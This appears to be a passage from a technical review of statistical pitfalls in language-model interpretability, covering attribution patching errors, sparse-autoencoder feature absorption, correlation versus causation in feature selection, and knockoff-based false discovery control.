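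The analogy breaks down when researchers average over prompts. The linear model in genomics gives everyone the same α_j and β_j, so a study can estimate each across the whole sample and multiply. In a language model both vary from prompt to prompt, and the estimand is the average of the products:

average of products = product of averages + covariance

Consider a feature with the following values on two prompt pairs.

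| Prompt pair | Change in activation | Gradient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The product of the averages is 1.5, but the feature has no effect on either pair. In a large sample split evenly between pairs like these two, both averages would differ clearly from zero, and the joint significance test would wrongly classify the feature as a mediator. The test can also miss a real mediator. If the change and the gradient are both 1 on half the pairs and both −1 on the rest, each average is zero even though the effect is 1 on every pair.

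Guo and colleagues measured the two terms for features they ablated to zero. They had selected these features by how well the activations predicted the model's answers on tasks such as naming a country's capital.

| Model | Estimates | Covariance larger than product of averages | Covariance reverses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 52% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 39% | 18% |
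| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 17% | 4% |

Large covariances are plausible for SAE features, which are inactive on most tokens and so vary a lot relative to their average. But the percentages are uncertain because the estimates come from small groups of similar prompts. With Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 0.1, the covariance differed significantly from zero in only 115 of the 743 cases that Guo and colleagues could test. Attribution patching already computes both numbers for every prompt, so researchers can avoid the problem without extra computation by multiplying them before averaging.

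## How reliable is attribution patching as a first screen?

Attribution patching multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, which gives the right average effect only if the product is close to the true effect on each prompt pair. Where the product is far off, a search that starts with this method can discard components that matter and keep others that don't.

### From exact patching to a single gradient

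Take a neuron whose activation is a on the harmful prompt and a + d on its harmless twin. Let f(a) be the model's output on the harmful prompt as a function of that activation. Activation patching measures how the output changes when the activation becomes a + d, and Taylor's theorem expands this change in powers of d:

f(a + d) − f(a) = g d + ½ h d² + remainder

Here g is the slope of the output at a, and h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, g d.

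Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* and estimated how much compute it needs. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the two forward passes and one backward pass for each prompt pair take about as much as four forward passes, however many components there are. Exact patching of every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes about 30,000 times as much compute. The table applies the same arithmetic to a million components.

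| Method | Forward passes, one prompt pair | Forward passes, 1,000 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every component | 1,000,000 | 1 billion |
| Attribution patching | 4 | 4,000 |
| Attribution patching, then exact patching of the top 1,000 | 1,004 | About 1 million |

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the gap is smaller for SAE features, because most features are inactive on any one prompt and have no effect there. If 5,000 of a million features are active somewhere in a prompt pair, exact patching takes 5,000 runs for that pair, which is still more than a thousand times the compute of attribution patching.

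Both papers recommend the procedure in the last row of the table, where attribution patching serves the same purpose as HIMA's short list in genomics. It has the same weakness, since nobody tests the components it misses. Nanda therefore considers false negatives much more serious than false positives at this stage.

### Important components with estimates near zero

Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives, one of which is saturated attention. An attention head scores each token and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1. As one token's score rises relative to the others, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

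Suppose the score is 6 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 2% of the true change. At the harmless prompt's score of −2, the slope is 0.105, so the estimate in the other direction is 8 × 0.105 = 0.84, close to the true 0.878. The choice between noising and denoising can determine whether the screen detects the component.

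The fix recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patch and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all heads adds less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's positive and negative effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 through a direct path and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear approximation overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

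To address this problem, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer in the example gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the sum, 1.1, by 11 instead of 12 because the component's own layer contributes nothing. The result, 0.1, matches the true effect here only by coincidence, but it is large enough to keep the component from dropping down the ranking.

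GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer. It helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for single pairs.

### Checking what the screen discarded

Neither fix guarantees that the screen has caught everything, so Kramár and colleagues also devised a check on the discarded components.

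1. Set aside the components with the largest estimates.
2. Patch a random subset of the rest all at once, on a random prompt pair, and record the change in output. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
3. For each component, compare the average change in the runs that patched it with the average in the runs that didn't. The difference estimates its effect.
4. For a threshold θ, test the hypothesis that the component's effect is at least θ. Find the smallest θ at which the test rejects this hypothesis for every discarded component.

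The check gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that the screen missed. It reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that at least one component the screen discarded has an effect above θ. It needs no correction for the number of components, for the same reason that the joint significance test needs none for its two p-values. The check reaches a false conclusion only if it rules out an effect above θ for every component, including one that really has such an effect.

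The number of components still affects how low the bound can go. Among a million discarded components with no effect, the largest chance error will be about five standard errors, so θ cannot fall much below six standard errors. More runs shrink the standard error.

The check also assumes that effects roughly add up when the researcher patches many components together. Kramár and colleagues show that, in a simple model of pairwise interactions, the bias in a component's estimate equals the sum of its interactions with other components, multiplied by the share of components patched in each run. Patching smaller subsets therefore reduces the bias but requires more runs.

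### Agreement with exact patching

Published comparisons of attribution patching with activation patching range from almost perfect agreement to none. Nanda found that the approximation works decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Attribution patching assumes that the output responds linearly to a change in the activation, which can be less accurate for larger changes.

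Attribution patching is relatively reliable for single SAE features. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) patched about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) measured a correlation of 0.006 for the combined output of all neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Large on a similar task. Replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output, raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same number of passes. This method treats some nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention weights, as constants.

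Attribution patching can also be inaccurate for connections between components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that its estimates for connections explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. For the connection with the largest estimate, the effect levelled off as the patch grew, so the initial slope overstated the full effect.

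Good results on one model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7 the correlation was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a type of perturbation whose exact effect was negative.

Researchers already use attribution patching to study deception. *The Point of No Return* (2026) ranks attention heads by the estimated effect of replacing their activations across a whole deceptive sentence with those from an honest continuation. A linear approximation may be inaccurate for a change this large, so the ranking would need to be confirmed with exact patching.

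### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang tried to predict which estimates are wrong by calculating the largest term that attribution patching usually drops, ½ h d². They divide its size by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score:

reliability score = |½ h d²| / |g d|

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. Suppose the gradient g is 0.5, the change in activation d is 2 and the second derivative h is −0.4. The estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and the second-order term is ½ × (−0.4) × 4 = −0.8. The score is 0.8, and adding the term to the estimate corrects it to 0.2. For an attention head, whose activation is a list of numbers, h is a matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), but the score works the same way.

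In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 helps detect the repeated name in the task with Mary and John. Its exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a shortlist of the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang flag a component. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

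The corrected estimate is still only about half the true effect. The score underestimated the error, which was 3.4 times the original estimate rather than 1.32 times. The difference comes from the remainder, which is small only when the patch is small.

Some earlier corrections to attribution patching use local curvature, meaning the curvature of the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the layers after the component. In three models, the curvature of the whole network's output was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting them.

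This comparison probably understates the importance of local curvature. By the chain rule, the curvature that a neuron's activation function adds to the output is proportional to how strongly the neuron influences the output, and the local formula Zhang and Wang tested omits this factor. Their other results suggest that local curvature matters a lot for neurons. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same effect on the output as patching it just after, but in Pythia-2.8B the typical error of the estimate was 35% before the function and 6% after it. The activation function must account for most of that difference. Researchers can avoid this part of the error without extra computation by taking the gradient after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do.

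### The second-order correction

The Hessian is usually too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only its product with d. To get this Hessian-vector product, Zhang and Wang compute the gradient, multiply it by d to get a single number, and differentiate that number. The whole calculation takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

For large patches, they split the change into several steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one. With K steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of K². The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

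| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The one-step correction increased the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were so large that the correction overshot. For facts, most of the error remained even after five steps.

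The one-step correction had little effect on the ranking. Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and exact effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 across tasks, and the correction changed it by at most 0.015. The gains from the correction were near the cutoff. On the names task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching alone found 19 of the top 20 heads, and with the correction it found all 20.

Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with attribution patching, flagging those with high reliability scores, and correcting only the flagged ones. On the names task in GPT-2 small, with a flagging threshold of 0.1, this kept 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, using 28% of the computation. Results were weaker on three other models. With a threshold of 0.3, the procedure flagged 7% to 19% of their components and reduced the typical error by 10% to 30%, compared with 72%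 to 90% from correcting every attention head.

The saving in computation is also doubtful. The reliability score requires the same Hessian-vector product as the correction, so a researcher who has scored every component already has every one-step correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components need several steps or exact patching, though it is still a rough guide. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two-thirds of those had smaller errors.

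For SAE features, the correction reduced the average error by more than 80%, although the errors were already tiny. That test patched feature directions into the residual stream and did not cover the curvature of the SAE's encoder, which Zhang and Wang leave to future work. The encoder sets a feature to zero unless its input is large enough, so the gradient through an inactive feature is usually zero. When it is, attribution patching assigns no effect to an earlier component that would switch the feature on. It could therefore miss such components wherever the gradient has to pass through an encoder, as it may when researchers trace how one feature affects another.

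### Learning from a few exact measurements

Exact patching of one component also reveals the error in its estimate. If other components have similar errors, a few exact measurements can improve many estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses this idea in a method called Guided-AP. With a budget of 256 exact measurements for one layer and one prompt, it works as follows.

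1. Sort the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and patch 64 neurons exactly, drawn at random and equally from the groups.
2. Find the median error of the 64 estimates.
3. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates exactly.
4. Add the median error to the estimates of all the other neurons.

The table compares methods on the names task in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

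| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of all 14,336, which is a reason not to use the second-order correction on a short list. A single Hessian-vector product can cover every component, but each component's result then includes its interactions with all the others. In Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, Zhang and colleagues found that a head's combined interactions were typically 77 times as large as its own curvature. Isolating that curvature takes a separate product for each component.

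Across three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than exactly patching the components with the largest estimates in the same time. But it adds little as a screen. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, and Guided-AP adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, which doesn't change their order.

The sample in step 1 needs to be random because neurons picked for their large estimates have unrepresentative errors, much as CpG sites that pass a screen have unrepresentative p-values in the same data. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the results were worse than with no shift in eight of nine settings.

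Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from 50 prompts and use it to correct the component's estimated average effect on new prompts. For factual questions, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% in two models, with no exact patching on the new prompts. But on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias there too, because they had measured mainly components with large estimates. Researchers can't tell in advance whether the correction will help, so they need to test it separately against exact effects on new prompts.

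### Errors that more prompts don't remove

The errors of attribution patching are mostly bias. Random errors would mostly cancel out over many prompts, but when Zhang and colleagues averaged effects over 100 prompts, the mean signed error across all heads was still 81% to 96% as large as the mean absolute error. If all the errors were the same size, this would mean that 90% to 98% of them had the same sign.

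Testing head L4H11 on more prompts would estimate the average linear approximation more precisely (it was 0.174 on the 50 prompts tested), but would not bring it closer to the true effect. A stricter cutoff would remove more of the underestimated components from the list while leaving overestimated ones on it.

Exact patching of the short list exposes false positives. If it is run on fresh prompts, its p-values are free of both the approximation error and the selection bias from screening. Kramár and colleagues relied on this step so heavily that they didn't measure how common false positives were.

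The components that the screen discards are harder to check than the ones it keeps. Suppose a researcher patches 300 randomly chosen discarded components exactly and finds no large effects. The 95% upper limit on the share with large effects is then about 1%, so up to about 10,000 of a million discarded components could still have large effects. Patching random subsets is more informative because each run tests thousands of components together. Even patching every component exactly, one at a time, would miss redundant ones.

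## Does a feature that tracks a behaviour also cause it?

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used attribution scores to assemble circuits out of SAE features. Many other studies instead pick the features that activate most strongly alongside a behaviour. This takes less work, but a feature can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it.

### Building a circuit from features

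Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M matches a verb to its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does", not "do", because the subject is "athlete". The researchers used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

1. Train SAEs on the residual stream and on the attention and neuron outputs of every layer. Each activation is then a sum of features plus an error, which is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
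2. Treat each feature and each error, at each token, as a node.
3. Estimate every node's indirect effect on each pair of prompts, and average over the pairs.
4. Keep the nodes whose average effect, ignoring the sign, exceeds a threshold.
5. Estimate the effect of each edge between nodes, and keep the edges that exceed a second threshold.

An edge's effect is the product of three numbers. If the upstream feature changes by 2 between the prompts, each unit of that change raises the downstream feature by 0.5, and each unit of the downstream feature raises the output by 0.3, the effect is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. For edges within the residual stream, the method subtracts any effect that passes through nodes in between.

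In step 3, attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which combines the slopes at ten points between the two activations instead of using only the slope at one end.

The SAE errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activations. Because the errors are also nodes, a mechanism the dictionary misses can still appear in the circuit, although nobody can interpret it.

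To measure faithfulness, Marks and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average value and calculated how much of the model's performance remained. A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of it, whereas a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to preserve half. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the features, because a single error node carries a whole 512-dimensional vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely reduced performance. The circuit they labelled by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it left most of the behaviour unexplained.

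### Where false members enter and true ones get lost

Every step of the method can add a component that plays no role or drop one that does. The table lists the main ways this can happen, inferred from the procedure rather than from errors that Marks and colleagues counted.

| Step | How a false member can enter | How a true member can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing activations into features | Its direction overlaps with that of a true member | The mechanism lies in the SAE's error |
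| Estimating effects | The approximation overstates its effect | The approximation understates its effect, or a backup hides it |
| Averaging over prompts | A few unusual prompts dominate a small sample | Positive and negative effects cancel |
| Applying the threshold | The threshold ignores how uncertain the average is | Several features share one concept, and each falls short |
| Labelling by hand | Its most striking examples suggest the wrong role | A person dismisses it as irrelevant |

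The threshold applies only to the size of the estimated effect, with no test of whether the estimate could be due to chance. A node whose average effect is large enough passes whether that average comes from ten pairs or a thousand.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether a circuit is useful, with a procedure called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

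The classifier's circuit had 67 features. After looking at the text that activated each one and the words it promoted, the researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50% in the gender column. The worst group is the one of these four on which the classifier is least accurate.

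| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without the 55 features, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the 55 features that most affect gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Without 55 neurons picked in a similar way | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

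This is good evidence that the 55 features together carried most of the gender signal, but much weaker evidence about any single feature. Removing a feature that does nothing doesn't change the results, so the table could look the same if 20 of the 55 had been included by mistake. To find those, the researchers would have had to restore the features one at a time, and even that could miss features that can substitute for each other.

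### When the dictionary creates the correlation

Neighbouring CpG sites are correlated for biological reasons. SAE features can be entangled simply because of how the SAE divides up a concept.

Feature splitting occurs when a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, "math" might split into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. They don't consider this much of a problem for interpretation, since both features are easy to recognise. But as noted earlier, splitting can hide a concept from a search with an effect threshold.

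Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model has a feature that activates on words starting with S, but not on "short". A second feature, which responds to variants of "short", activates on that word instead. Its direction is only slightly aligned with "starts with S" (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but it activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the concept. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating this second feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating what remained had no significant effect.

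The penalty that keeps SAE activations sparse causes a general feature to stay off whenever a more specific one is on. If "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each, two separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on the word "short". A single "short" feature that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well, with a penalty of √2, or 1.41.

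Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with a general concept, present 25% of the time, and a specific one, present 5% of the time and only alongside the general one. The two concepts have a correlation of 0.40, but after absorption their features are never active together and have a correlation of −0.11. Someone who searched for entangled features by checking which ones tend to be active together, as geneticists do when they look for correlated sites, would miss this pair. When the simulated concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered both perfectly.

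Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They counted a case only if the main features did not activate at all and one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest, so their rates are probably too low.

Absorption makes the result of a circuit search depend on which words the prompts contain. Only prompts that include "short" would bring in the feature that supplies that word's first letter. Its label would make it look like a false member of the circuit, even though it has a real effect. In the gender experiment, a feature for the name "Mary" might similarly absorb "female" and keep supplying gender after the researchers remove the general feature.

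Features can also fail to activate on text that closely resembles their usual examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new text similar to the examples that activate a feature, and checked whether the feature activated again. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts. Poor imitation by the language model did not explain the failures, because human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. The share of unreliable features may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four-fifths of the features they sampled, including the rarest.

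### Ranking features by their activation

Common tests of features often address only one of the two effects, α_j and β_j, that make a feature a mediator.

| Test | Does the behaviour or prompt change the feature? | Does the feature change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare activations on two kinds of text | Yes, but possibly through some other difference between the texts | Not tested |
| Insert or rephrase words | Shows which words matter | Not tested |
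| Ablate to zero, or steer by adding the feature's direction | Not tested | Tested |
| Patch in the value from a paired prompt | Tested jointly | Tested jointly |

Ranking features by how well their activation predicts the model's output looks as though it covers both columns, but it is still only an association. Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with Gemma-2-9B, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features with an importance score calculated from activations and outputs. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the feature in 23rd place raised it to 40.3%. (They picked this example afterwards for its contrast.)

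They also prove that no score of this kind can determine an intervention's effect in general. Suppose a model has two activations, and two prompts give them the values (1, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs of 1 and 3. The output could be the first activation plus t times the second, for any t, because the second is zero on both prompts. Steering the second activation up by one unit would then change the output by t, which the data don't determine. A correlation, a rank test or a regression on these two prompts would give the same result for every t.

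Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and Guo and colleagues had at most eleven prompts in each group of comparable ones. Nearly all of a typical steering change pointed in directions in which those prompts did not vary. Many more prompts would cover more directions and weaken this argument. But a score based on association could still be wrong, for reasons that Guo and colleagues separate exactly. They take a linear probe, which here is a regression of the output on one feature's activation, and compare the change it predicts with the first-order effect calculated from gradients:

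probe's prediction − first-order effect = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

Curvature is the difference between the slope across prompts and the model's slope at each prompt. If the output is 0 when the activation is 0 and 1 when it is 4, the probe's slope is 0.25, but small changes to the activation may have no effect on the output at either point. The omitted-variable term covers everything that varies with the feature across prompts but that the intervention doesn't change, and everything the intervention changes that the probe doesn't measure. Splitting and absorption can contribute to this term by spreading a concept across several features. The covariance is the one described earlier for averages of products, and it is zero when steering by a fixed amount.

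Guo and colleagues then ablated single features and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change in the output, counting only ablations that had some effect.

| Model | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign | Gradient predicts an effect, probe almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
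| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probe's scores look worse than guessing, but a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero for any feature active only on earlier tokens. A probe that read every token would do better, although Guo and colleagues found that averaging over tokens still led to overestimated effects. The gradient's scores are more informative because they compare its predictions with the results of actual ablations.

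Guo and colleagues found that sets of features chosen by gradient had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every combination of model and task. Their advantage over sets chosen by the importance score from the Turkish example held in only three of the four models. These results come from one layer per model, and only 23 of the features chosen by the importance score came from Llama-3.1-8B.

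Work on steering also suggests that features that track a behaviour may have little effect on it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features whose activations match the words they seem to represent from features that make the model produce those words. The second kind steer much better than the first, which are relatively ineffective even when they look relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering, and that adding features split from the same concept could help.

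### Cue words mistaken for reasoning

Several studies have identified "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. Worked solutions also contain distinctive words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that tracks those words would also be identified as a reasoning feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026).

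The features tested were the 100 in each combination of model, layer and dataset whose average activation differed most between the two kinds of text, relative to its spread. Inserting a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

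Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining features by having another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for two kinds of counterexample. One was text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature above half its maximum on the original solutions. The other was a rephrased worked solution that kept the activation below 5% of that maximum. All 248 features failed, typically because they responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

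The study suggests the sparsity penalty as a possible explanation. Suppose the word "wait" contributes a strength of 1 in one direction, while the rest of the reasoning has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. A penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every coefficient leaves the cue word at 0.8 and sets about 95% of the others to zero. This deliberately simple model of an SAE shows how a dictionary could lose the reasoning while keeping the cue word.

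The result is strong evidence against calling these features reasoning features based on their activations, but it doesn't show whether any of them helps the model reason. A feature for "wait" might well cause the model to go back and check its work. The standard is also very strict, since a few successful counterexamples are enough to reject a feature. Some of the interpretable features that Tian and colleagues tested would probably fail the rephrasing test too, because they often don't activate on text that people consider equivalent.

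Ma and colleagues tested causation by strongly amplifying just three features in Gemma-3-12B. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but some were large. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the amplification probably disrupted the model's answers in general. The test is therefore weak evidence of what the features do at normal strength.

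### Removing features for single words

A feature that responds to one word is a much easier case, because its meaning is hardly in doubt. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, set such features to zero wherever they were active and measured the change in the model's score for that word as the next token. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features of similar strength. In 178 of 208 layers across five models, zeroing the single-word features lowered the score significantly more than zeroing the controls did, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

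Each of the 208 tests compares two groups of features within a layer, so a significant result doesn't mean that every feature in the layer matters. When ablated, only 13% of features for ordinary nouns changed the score by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features for numbers. All 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B passed the test, but only 9 of 26 layers did in Gemma-3-1B with one type of SAE.

Cho and colleagues measured an outcome that favours a positive result. They selected features whose directions resemble a word's own representation in the model, and removing such a direction may lower that word's score almost automatically. They partly addressed this with a second set of controls that resembled word representations just as closely, and the difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they checked. The study shows that these features affect their own word's score, but it does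 not show that a feature for an abstract behaviour causes that behaviour.

Calling some of these features "necessary" is also too strong. With the LlamaScope SAEs, used for two of the models, the word's rank stayed within about twice its original value after 96% to 98% of ablations, measured at the same layer. Cho and colleagues attribute this to other features that carry the same information. With the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2, the figure was 62% to 71%. These figures come from different models, but results also differed between two types of SAE on the same model. In Gemma-3-1B, the word kept its approximate rank 91% of the time with GemmaScope and 68% with an SAE trained by another method, BatchTopK.

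## Which procedures control false discoveries inside a model, and do they work?

Cho and colleagues corrected for multiple testing across groups of features. Other procedures are meant to control the error rate for a list of individual features or to test a whole circuit. The guarantees apply to different claims. Some procedures test for association with a label, while others measure the effect of an intervention.

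### A synthetic copy of every feature

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced a way to control the FDR without p-values. Enkhbayar applied a later version, Model-X knockoffs, to SAE features.

1. Create a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels. The copies must resemble the originals so closely that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged.
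2. Fit one regression that predicts the label from all the features and all the copies.
3. Calculate a contest statistic for each feature: W_j = |coefficient of feature j| − |coefficient of its copy|.
4. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t) is at most q.
5. Report every feature with W_j ≥ t.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large losses estimates how many of the large wins are due to chance. If 40 features win by at least 0.3 and three lose by at least that much, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, and the procedure can report the 40 at q = 0.1.

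Knockoffs also reduce signal leakage. A bystander's copy is as correlated with the true feature as the bystander is, so the bystander has no advantage over its copy. This works only if the true feature is among the candidates.

The 1 in the numerator distinguishes this threshold, called knockoff+, from a simpler version without the full guarantee. It also means the procedure must report at least 1/q features or none, because even if no feature loses, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of wins. The minimum is 10 features at q = 0.1, 20 at q = 0.05 and 100 at q = 0.01. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) points out that the list can be empty even when several p-values are far below the Bonferroni cutoff. If only six features carry a behaviour, knockoff+ at q = 0.1 will usually miss all of them, however strong their effects.

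### Testing the claims about 129 features

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and an SAE for one layer of Pythia-70M. Estimating the correlations reliably takes more sentences than features, so he kept only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features. At q = 0.1 the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have lost by 0.158 or more, because a twelfth would raise the ratio to (1 + 12)/129, which exceeds 0.1.

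Enkhbayar says the guarantee requires no assumption of normality, but the experiment generated the copies from a Gaussian (normal) model, and SAE activations are far from normal. The feature with the third-highest W is active on only 5% of inputs, whereas its copy is non-zero on nearly all of them and often negative. Swapping the two would be easy to detect, which violates the requirement in step 1. A useless feature might then win more or less than half of its contests, so the true FDR could be above or below 0.1.

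Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of features not selected are noise or spurious correlations. The test doesn't support this, because a feature can also miss the threshold if its association is weak or if another feature duplicates it. The null hypothesis is that a feature adds no information about the label once the other features are known. If two features are exact duplicates, neither adds information once the other is known, so the null hypothesis is true for both, even if both track sentiment perfectly.

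Judging by Enkhbayar's figures, the list seems incomplete. Of the 512 features, 332 beat their copies and at most 180 lost. If uninformative features win and lose equally often, the surplus of 152 wins must come from informative features, so there are probably at least that many. The list contains 129 features, and the procedure estimates that up to 12 are false, which leaves about 117 informative ones. About 35 informative features would then be missing, although chance alone could shift the surplus by about 20.

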